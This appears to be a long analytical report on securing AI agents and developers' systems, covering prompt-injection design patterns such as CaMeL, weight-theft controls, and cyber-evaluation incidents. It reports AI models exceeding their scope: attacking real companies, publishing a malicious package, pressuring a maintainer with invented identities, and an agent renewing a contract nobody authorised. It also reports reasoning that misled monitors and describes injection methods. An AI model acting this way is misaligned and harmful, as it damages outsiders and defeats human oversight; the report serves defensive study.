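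The alternative is to accept that an attack may fool the model and to build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can't do much harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once a large language model (LLM) agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes six patterns for doing this.

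| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result | The agent can do only what somebody listed in advance |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted material | Change the contents of an action, such as the text of an email | The agent can't choose its next action from what it finds |
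| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified | Some tasks don't divide up this way |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, with no tools, reads untrusted text | Falsify what the reading model returns | The planner works without seeing the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Falsify data passing through the program | The program must provide for the whole task in advance |
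| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence anything done before the deletion | The answer can't respond to details of the request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten imagined products and judged the results by reasoning, without measuring attacks. Their cases show that the same pattern can reduce one product's usefulness much more than another's. An email assistant loses little by planning its actions before it reads any email, because a stranger's email should rarely decide what it does. A coding agent loses a lot under their safest design. It sees only a strictly formatted description of outside code, with method names of perhaps 30 characters at most, so it can't read the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on.

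CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual LLM pattern with code-then-execute. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a CaMeL plan. A user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. The privileged model, which receives only the user's request, writes a short program that reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the message. The quarantined model reads the channel but has no tools. An instruction planted in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the channel.

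The planted text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool runs, ordinary software checks these labels against a policy, which could block messages to any address taken from an untrusted channel. Without that policy, the program would run as planned and send the message to the attacker.

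CaMeL's published tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated tasks such as banking and travel. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises those tests as showing much better security than three common defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both that paper and the CaMeL paper, and Debenedetti, another CaMeL author, co-wrote the design patterns paper, so these assessments are not independent of CaMeL's creators.

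The new experiments in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* revealed an easily missed dependency in CaMeL's guarantee. CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

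The first two agents correctly treated the instruction as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. Its planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added an email to the plan. The data leaked even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules. As with the emailed prompt at Anthropic, an outsider's text had entered through the input meant for the user's.

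Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 per cent is an average over the benchmark's attacks, and the applicant case shows that an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, so the figure alone doesn't show a buyer that ordinary CaMeL is good enough for several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no security policies, so their results concern attacks that add actions and don't show how well any policy stops falsified data.

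### What moves to another model, and what needs rebuilding

CaMeL's software runs outside the model, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends it for companies that can't retrain a model or see inside it. A firm can replace the planning model with another supplier's, and the software will still restrict the agent to its program and check the labels. The swap mainly affects how well the agent does its job, because a weaker planner writes worse programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, across five models, the loss of usefulness tended to shrink as the models got better.

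After changing the underlying model, a firm that relies on a trained defence should therefore first test whether attacks now succeed, while a firm that uses CaMeL should first test whether the agent can still do its work.

Adapting CaMeL to a different product takes more rebuilding than switching to a different model. CaMeL treats the outputs of some tools as trustworthy, and each firm has to decide which ones. A company calendar, for example, may look safe even though outsiders can send invitations to it. The firm must also write a policy for each sensitive tool. Each policy covers one action at a time, so it can't easily express a rule about the whole job, such as "close every incident ticket you open". CaMeLoT adds such rules and checks the agent's program before any of it runs, although it may reject some safe programs. The programming language also matters. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points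 out that features of Python make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of information.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen need still more work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL in which the planner writes a full program, with branches for different situations, before seeing the screen. A quarantined vision model then answers questions about screenshots, and a further check stops the run if it detects an attack. The planner, tools and checks all differ from the original's, so CaMeL's AgentDojo results don't apply to this version.

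A product can borrow an idea from another design without gaining its security guarantee. Chrome's agent has a User Alignment Critic, a second model that approves or vetoes each action based on a description of the action, without seeing the web page. Google Cloud calls the critic "partially inspired" by CaMeL. In Chrome, however, the planning model reads web pages, and the critic's decision is a model's judgement, which can be wrong. The critic may be very good, but Google hasn't published an attack success rate for it, and CaMeL's guarantee can't substitute for one.

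### Confirming a purchase when everyone is asleep

Developers widely recommend asking the user before an agent buys something. Chrome's agent tries to pause before a purchase and either gets permission or asks the user to complete it. Meta's example travel assistant also asks the user first, which is how it follows the Rule of Two.

Suppose a chain of dental clinics wants to use this control in an agent that reorders supplies between midnight and six. The agent reads stock lists, suppliers' emails and suppliers' websites. The mechanism is a person who compares each order with what the clinics need and rejects the bad ones. It depends on:

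- software that recognises a purchase before it goes through;
- a pause that the agent can't skip;
- a person who is there to answer;
- enough detail on the screen to spot a wrong item, seller or price;
- few enough requests for the person to read each one.

Overnight, nobody is there to answer the approval request, so the outcome depends on what the software does after a timeout, a setting that hardly matters in an attended browser. If the software approves the order after ten minutes without a reply, the control no longer exists. Cancelling the order preserves the control, but the clinics run out of gloves.

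The simplest replacement is to hold all orders until morning, which keeps human approval and may be fine if suppliers' deadlines allow it. But a manager who arrives to find 60 orders may not read them all. Claude Code's users approved about 93 per cent of requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests multiplied. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Still, it would be better to show the manager only the unusual orders, which requires a rule for what counts as unusual.

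Fixed limits in the payment system can serve as the rule. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The clinics could allow only known suppliers, listed items and their own delivery addresses, with a maximum for each order and another for each night. Both maximums are needed because, with only a £200 limit on each order, 40 orders in one night could cost £8,000.

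An example in OpenAI's guide shows why limits on supplier and price aren't enough. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. So the clinics' agent should be able to buy only listed goods, and a person should approve any renewal.

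CaMeLoT includes a stricter rule for payments, which blocks any whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. The restriction on recipients suits the clinics, because bank details should come from their own register of suppliers, never from an email announcing a new account. The restriction on amounts would block nearly every order, because the price comes from the supplier's website. The clinics could take prices from an agreed catalogue, or accept the website's price and rely on the spending limits.

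They could also ask for confirmation earlier. CaMeLoT can check a plan for a missing approval step before any tool runs. If the agent wrote its plan at five in the afternoon, the manager could approve a new supplier before going home, and the agent wouldn't get stuck waiting for approval at three in the morning.

Replacing the manager with a second model is harder to justify. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to approve commands, and it misses about 17 per cent of actions in which the agent goes further than it should. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. The 17 per cent figure comes from coding work and shouldn't be applied to dental supplies, so the clinics would need a figure of their own before relying on a model. Meta also accepts that its rule fits background jobs badly, and it treats supervision by other AI agents as a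 matter for further research.

The clinics have replaced human confirmation with fixed limits, which are a weaker control. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a hotel description containing an instruction for a booking agent to choose the expensive suite. A traveller would probably notice that before paying. The clinics' limits would let a similar trick through if the more expensive gloves were on the list and under the maximum. The limits cap the night's losses but don't catch every bad order, which may be good enough for gloves but not for dental scanners.

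To retest, the clinics should plant instructions in a product description and in a supplier's email that gives new bank details. They should also plant instructions in any notes the agent keeps from night to night, because an injection saved there would return each time the agent starts. They should try splitting a large order into small ones, and switch off the approval service to see whether orders still go through. In each test, they should check what the payment system did, whatever the agent reports. If nobody tested what happens when an attacker takes over a genuine supplier's account, the record should state that.

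### Guidance that names no product

Several bodies write guidance for agents in general. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection as the most significant risk to agents, as Nikolaou and colleagues note. It also publishes a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. NIST has an initiative on standards for agents, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry consortium, writes for a similarly broad audience. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that decisions about memory, access to tools and delegation between agents can contain an attack or make it worse.

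Agent security guidance that doesn't specify settings can apply to many products. A bank can use the same list of risks for agents from three suppliers and keep using it after replacing one of them. But leaving out settings also makes compliance hard to judge. One principle in OpenAI's enterprise guide, which is written in much the same way, is to limit an agent's access "when possible". One clinic might give its agent a key that expires after an hour and works only for listed suppliers, while another gives its agent a permanent administrator's key and says nothing narrower was possible. Both could claim to follow the principle, and an assessor would struggle to show that the second clinic is wrong.

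The clinics can solve this by writing their own setting under each principle, such as "The ordering agent's key expires after one hour and cannot add a supplier." An assessor can check whether that is true. People still have to judge whether an hour is short enough, but they are now all judging the same setting.

There is also a strong case for product-specific guidance, because many failures happen in details that general guidance wouldn't cover. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented. In the most direct one, an attacker put a settings file in a shared project, and Claude Code ran a command from that file during startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The general rule "Assume context is untrusted" applies here, but few administrators would have thought to check the order of a program's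 startup steps.

Customers also need information that a general standard can't supply, such as which protections they are getting and how the product performed in tests. According to Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome, the extension runs as a Cowork session on some subscription plans and in an older form on others, and Cowork's own safeguards apply only in Cowork sessions. Two employees with the same extension may therefore have different protection. Anthropic also publishes test results for its browser agents, partly to help customers decide whether to deploy them.

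Product guidance goes out of date quickly, so a firm that copies it should note the version and date. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, reported in September that Anthropic had recently made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Advice from earlier in the year assumed that users would approve commands themselves. Published designs can also include features that have not been built. Parker described a Chrome agent with two lists of sites, one of sites it may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type, but in December 2025 Google had built only the second.

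## Judging whether a laboratory's internal controls suit another organisation

The dependency test also works for the controls a laboratory applies to its own staff, machines and tests. These controls depend more than product defences do on how many people the organisation employs, who owns its building and how large its models are.

### What each control depends on

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends two-person approval for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. The rule helps only if the second person understands the request and feels free to refuse it, which is doubtful when the request comes from the company's founder.

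The control also works only if there is no other way to reach the weights. An automated account with permanent access can reach them without anyone's approval. In 2026, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access, but it gave no figures.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's compromise is a restricted interface that lets researchers send inputs to the model and get results back without reading the weights. A laboratory that adopts it may have to replace some of its tools, because popular software for debugging and for studying how models work reads the weights in full.

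A block on outbound traffic needs a short list of exceptions and has to be in force on every machine that matters. A rule on the company's main network does not cover a test machine that a supplier has connected to the internet separately.

The term "hardware-held keys" can refer to two controls. One is a physical key that employees need to log in, which stops a thief who has only a password. The other is a tamper-resistant device that stores the encryption key for the weights and never reveals it. This device protects stored copies of the weights, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls that server can copy them from its memory without obtaining the key. RAND recommended building similar devices for AI that would let people use a model without being able to read its weights, but in 2024 these still needed development.

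### One egress limit, two models

A limit on outgoing data depends on the size of the model. The following illustrative figures assume a cap of one megabyte a second, eight times the one-megabit cap in the earlier example.

| What the thief takes | From 1 terabyte of weights | From a 14-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 11.6 days | 3.9 hours |
| A copy compressed to a quarter of the size | 2.9 days | 58 minutes |
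| A tenth of the file's size | 28 hours | 23 minutes |

The second row is there because a thief may not need the full file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently. Part of a model may also be dangerous. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller, which gives the last row.

A developer can choose a limit by dividing the size of the weights, after this discount, by the time its defenders need to notice a theft and stop it. If a small developer has nobody watching between eight on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning, that time is at least 60 hours. The limit is then about 460 kilobytes a second for the terabyte model and 6.5 kilobytes a second for the 14-gigabyte model. A service writing answers to a hundred customers at once might send 20 kilobytes of text a second, so the developer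 would have to exceed the smaller limit to run it. Paying someone to watch at weekends would allow a higher limit.

RAND acknowledges that rate limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

Limits on how much data each person can take out need a similar calculation. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out one gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the data were enough. An organisation that copies the monthly quota but not the limit on accounts could therefore lose most of the protection.

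Anthropic found that setting limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. A small developer would also learn how data leaves its own network, even if its limit were too loose to stop a theft.

### What hardening cost Anthropic

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic said it did this because its Mythos models had become attractive to well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous agents, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly.

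Anthropic cut the number of accounts with permanent access and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, and retired old configurations and shared services. It also tightened the isolated environments its workloads run in and extended monitoring of individual machines.

About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

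Anthropic gave no total cost. If each of the 150 engineers spent two months on the work, that would be 25 person-years, without counting the researchers or the delayed products. Few small developers could spare that much labour, but they might not have to. Part of Anthropic's work was undoing earlier decisions by retiring old systems and removing access people already had. A new company can block outbound traffic from its first day, before anyone has built a product that relies on open access.

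Outsiders can't tell how much safer Anthropic became from the fact that it reassigned 150 engineers. They would need to know the exit criteria, the number of permanent accounts before and after, and the exceptions to the traffic block. Anthropic's description includes none of these. A buyer would learn even less by asking a smaller supplier how many engineers it reassigned.

### Four organisations that might copy the controls

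#### A small developer

Anthropic argued in 2023 that even new laboratories without large resources can implement two-person approval. They can obtain the software, but a start-up of five people may have no independent second person to approve access. It could ask its outside security firm to do this, provided someone there knows enough to question a request.

RAND advises organisations at the lower security levels to rely on established products and cloud providers, because security tools they write themselves are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them. A standard cloud provider also meets RAND's SL2 requirement for a guarded data centre. Another SL2 measure is to have qualified staff on call day and night. In 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles. In a company of 20, the same share would be one person, who couldn't be on call every night,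 but the company could use an outside firm to provide the staff.

A small developer's best first step is probably to keep its model weights in a few monitored places, since RAND treats this as a prerequisite for many other controls. This is also easier for a company that has few copies of its weights.

#### A developer that will release its weights

RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download, run, modify or inspect. Once the developer has published the weights, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. The egress limit and the encryption of stored copies no longer keep those weights secret, although they may still protect customer data or the next model.

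Theft still matters before release because the developer may not have finished its safety tests, and a thief would take away its choice not to publish after seeing the results. The controls therefore need to stay in place until the developer makes a final decision to publish, even if it has already announced a release date.

Integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the weights without authorisation, matters more after release than before it. An attacker who slips a hidden change into the weights just before publication could reach everyone who downloads them. RAND's benchmarks concentrate on theft, so a developer that follows them may not be well protected against tampering. Two-person approval is still useful if it covers changing and publishing the weights as well as reading them. Hardware-held keys also have a new use, because the developer can sign the official file with one and users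 can then check that their copy matches. The signature doesn't prove that the file was sound when the developer signed it, so the developer also needs records of how it built the model and who changed it. Anthropic recommended roughly this in 2023, when it called for a chain of custody for AI systems.

#### A partner's data centre

A developer may run its model on machines in another company's building. That company's staff can then reach the hardware and may also control the network. Anthropic required such companies to have equivalent controls, including approval for access, separation from other systems, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration testing.

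Whether a control is "equivalent" depends partly on who approves access. If two data centre employees approve each other's access, they are following the rule as written, but the developer is trusting one company when it meant to trust two independent people. At least one approver should work for the developer. OpenAI's conditions for partner countries go further, requiring its direct approval for any access to its models, intellectual property or information systems. This protects the weights only if the partner's equipment enforces it, since a technician with a key to the server room may not need an account.

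The developer also has to know about every connection out of the building, including any the partner uses for maintenance, because a limit on the developer's own link doesn't slow a copy sent through another. If the machines decrypt the weights on the partner's premises, keeping the key at the developer's headquarters doesn't stop someone copying them from memory. OpenAI says it assesses the risk before each new deployment, and accepts that some models may be unsuitable for some locations. For a model valuable enough for a state to try to steal, refusing to send the weights may be the only adequate control.

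#### An evaluator using a hosted model

An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's servers never holds the model's weights, so it does not need controls on copying them. It does need to protect its account key and its unpublished test questions.

Its most important control is a block on outgoing traffic, which it needs for containment. A limit on the amount of outgoing data is a poor substitute, because an attack on a third party's website may need very little data. Anthropic and one of its evaluators saw the consequences of a missing block in July 2026.

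### The environment that nobody had checked

Anthropic had hired Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models and helps run them. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, the model must break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks because the aim was to measure their capabilities.

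Anthropic's instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look, but the machines were connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies caused this, and neither knew about the open connection.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. This led Anthropic to start reviewing its records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three intrusions, the earliest dating from April. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

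In the first case, Irregular's fictional company shared a name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's internal systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

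The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The three intrusions occurred across six of those runs. Dividing three by 141,006 does not give the risk per test, because the runs differed in their tasks and in whether the internet was really open, and the review turned out to have missed cases.

Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Either company would probably have discovered the problem in minutes if it had tried to open an outside website from a test machine before starting. Anthropic also said that live monitoring and closer reading of transcripts and network logs could have helped.

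Anthropic ran the tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic, but not the companies the models attacked. The April hardening programme didn't help either, and Anthropic concedes that it overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

An outside assessor who reads that a test environment is "isolated" should ask which systems it is isolated from, who last tested the isolation, and how. If two companies share the work, one has to be responsible for the test and show the other the result.

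### What the larger review found

In August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR to examine independently, it noticed a batch that its first search, which used an AI agent, had missed. The batch contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs, all in tests built by the same partner.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cyberattacks. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

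This is much better evidence than the July review, because it didn't depend on Anthropic already knowing which environments were open. It still leaves some uncertainty, because a first scan can miss things and Anthropic used one of its own models to judge the rest. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* repeats Anthropic's account of the missed batch, so it isn't independent confirmation, which METR's investigation could provide.

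Few organisations could copy the exercise, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* doubts that more than a few other developers could run one on this scale. A small evaluator with 500 runs has an easier job. If it kept its network logs, it can search them for every outside address and have a person read the matching transcripts.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, which seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that it had made overly strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model was more willing to admit that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping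 only when the evidence was unambiguous.

An evaluator copying the fix needs further layers of protection besides closing the open connection, because a model that explains away evidence may also misuse an opening that nobody has thought of. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is still too often to do without those layers. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict behaviour on real systems.

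### The practices Anthropic asked of its testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them after setting new practices. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them too. The practices apply in full to cyber tests that partners run with their own software. Customers using ordinary, safeguarded models are exempt, but some of the practices would suit them too.

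#### Isolation

By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's servers. The account key for that connection stays outside the sandbox, and someone checks the configuration before every evaluation.

Any evaluator that controls its own machines can do this with a hosted model, without special access from the developer. It should also switch off any web search that runs on the developer's servers, because that traffic doesn't pass through the evaluator's firewall. An evaluator that rents a ready-made environment, as Anthropic in effect did, needs permission to test the connections itself. The practice doesn't suit a business agent that needs the internet, such as the dental clinics' ordering agent. The clinics would need a list of permitted sites instead, with the weaknesses such lists have.

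#### Checks before a run

Anthropic wants testers to ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, and then to try to escape. If the model succeeds, it should stop and report the escape. People must supervise the trial closely, and it should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends a long trial because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a short trial could miss a rare escape.

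Testing a sandbox by having a capable model try to escape it is the hardest practice for outsiders to adopt, because the safeguards on released models may block the attempt. A researcher with an ordinary account can still review the sandbox's configuration and manually try to connect out of it. Those checks would have caught the open connection at Irregular, but they might miss an unknown flaw in the sandbox software.

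The second check confirms that the task can be solved within the rules. Models that can't complete a task tend to look for other ways, and in two of the July cases Claude turned to outside systems after failing to reach its intended target. Anyone who writes tests can adopt this check. It requires a worked solution and someone to run it in the finished environment, because a task that could be solved on the author's laptop may become impossible if a server goes offline.

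#### Explicit scope

Every prompt should state which targets, actions and networks are permitted. Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a configuration error leaves the model with internet access, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and the model may reason that whatever it has reached can't be the real internet.

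Any outsider can state an explicit scope today, including a business writing instructions for an ordinary agent, and doing so takes almost no effort. But it only works if the model obeys. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5, by contrast, was the model most willing to act against out-of-scope targets in Anthropic's later tests. An explicit scope is still useful, partly because it gives a monitor something to compare the model's behaviour with, but it can't replace a closed connection.

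#### Live monitoring

Anthropic asks testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout a run. The monitor can be another model or a set of rules, and it must be given the scope of the exercise. If the model under test goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. An early stop could have been useful in the four incidents, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

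An evaluator who runs the sandbox can record the model's actions and network traffic without the developer's help. Evaluators can read the model's reasoning only if the developer supplies it, so they should ask for it before agreeing to a test.

An evaluator without access to a model's reasoning can still monitor it usefully, and the reasoning can even mislead a monitor. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read the reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's account that the environment was simulated. A simple rule that ends the run whenever a machine contacts an unlisted address doesn't depend on the model's account, but it won't catch harm done through a permitted address. To catch that, the evaluator needs a monitor that can interpret the model's actions.

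Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Because it built them after the incidents, this is weaker evidence that they would catch the next incident, which may look different.

### When the internet is open on purpose

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident that would have passed the most obvious of these checks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a skilled human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

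AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures come from one unusual exercise and shouldn't be used as general rates.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's human maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases an agent failed only because people were vigilant.

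The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of the 28th, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. As at Anthropic, the isolation protected the organisation running the test but not outsiders.

Anthropic's default of no internet access would have prevented the incident, but only by changing the test. Anthropic allows exceptions and says it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope. It doesn't say how reliable they must be. There are also options between full internet access and none. An evaluator that needs the internet only to download tools can put copies of them in the sandbox beforehand. One that wants realism can permit a few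 destinations, though the test will be less realistic than one with full access. AISI already used such detailed controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber tests.

The connection was open as intended, so checking it before the run would have achieved nothing here. Checking the task would have been more useful, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so making the task solvable would have removed only one cause of the misbehaviour.

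AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't clearly needed that instruction. Stating the scope explicitly might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but nobody has rerun the exercise to find out. Live monitoring looks like the strongest of the four practices for this case, because it still works when the connection has to stay open. AISI's general monitoring caught the problem on the fourth day. A monitor that checked actions against the scope could have ended the run at the first message to a stranger, and AISI is now introducing one.

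The AISI case also revealed a problem that Anthropic's four practices don't cover. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on the internet, and agents in later runs found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, which weakens the measurements as well as the containment. An evaluator who lets agents use the internet has to look for such leftovers between runs.

AISI admits that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It will now require a positive justification for internet access. An evaluator could handle this the way laboratories handle access to weights. One person would give the reason, a second would approve it, and the permission would expire, so that someone would have to justify access again for the next model.

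## Repeating a security test when the method is withheld

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 per cent of direct prompt injections from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to attack its other models. (In a direct injection the user types the attack, instead of planting it in a web page or email.) Outsiders can't repeat this test because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, as Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains. They can pay to use GPT-5.6 Sol and attack it in other ways, but that would be a different test, so OpenAI's figure could still be right even if their attacks succeeded 3 per cent of the time.

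Outsiders who don't have a security test's method can still work out what the reported figure means, and sometimes check part of it, but only if they know the conditions of the original test.

### The conditions of a test

Anyone repeating a test needs to know the model version, the surrounding software, the active safeguards, the set of attacks, the attacker's knowledge and budget, the number of attempts per target, and the rule for scoring a success. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards, may include only some of this information. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has enough detail to show why this information matters.

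On the same coding tests, without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56 per cent against Opus 5. A customer who reads that "Claude" resists over 99 per cent of attacks may be running the older model. Results also depend on settings. Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, lowered the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44 to 7.03 per cent in coding but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent in a browser. If the developer doesn't report the setting, a reader can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low for their own setup.

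The surrounding software can make a larger difference. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45 per cent of the time in coding and 29.7 per cent of the time in a browser. The tests used different attacks, so the software may not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who saw only the coding figure would greatly underestimate the risk in a browser.

When Anthropic turned on auto mode in its browser test, Opus 5's rate fell from 3.70 per cent to zero. Auto mode combines probes, which look for attacks in the material the model reads, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on. A Cowork customer who leaves auto mode off therefore has the probes but not the classifier, and Anthropic gives no browser rate for that combination.

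A different attack set can change which model looks safest. Cisco, a networking and security company, attacked 15 models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7 per cent of the single prompts and 24.7 per cent of the conversations, while Amazon's Nova Micro failed on 64.9 per cent of the single prompts and 30.9 per cent of the conversations. Many of these attacks seem to have been jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get help that the model should refuse, so the rates shouldn't be used to judge how well an agent resists a malicious web page.

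Cisco's study also found that turning on a single setting, reasoning, cut the conversation rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that none of the public benchmarks or model cards the researchers reviewed showed this kind of difference.

What it means for a safeguard to have "held" depends on the attacker's knowledge and budget. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, compared four models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It attacked each model with 1,000 random combinations of published techniques and 500 combinations guided by experts. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which had to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. On Grok 4.5, the random search found 63 and the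 expert-guided search found 385 from half as many tries. Finding one cost roughly $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost for those two above $14,200. By these estimates, a tester with a $100 budget might well have reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards held.

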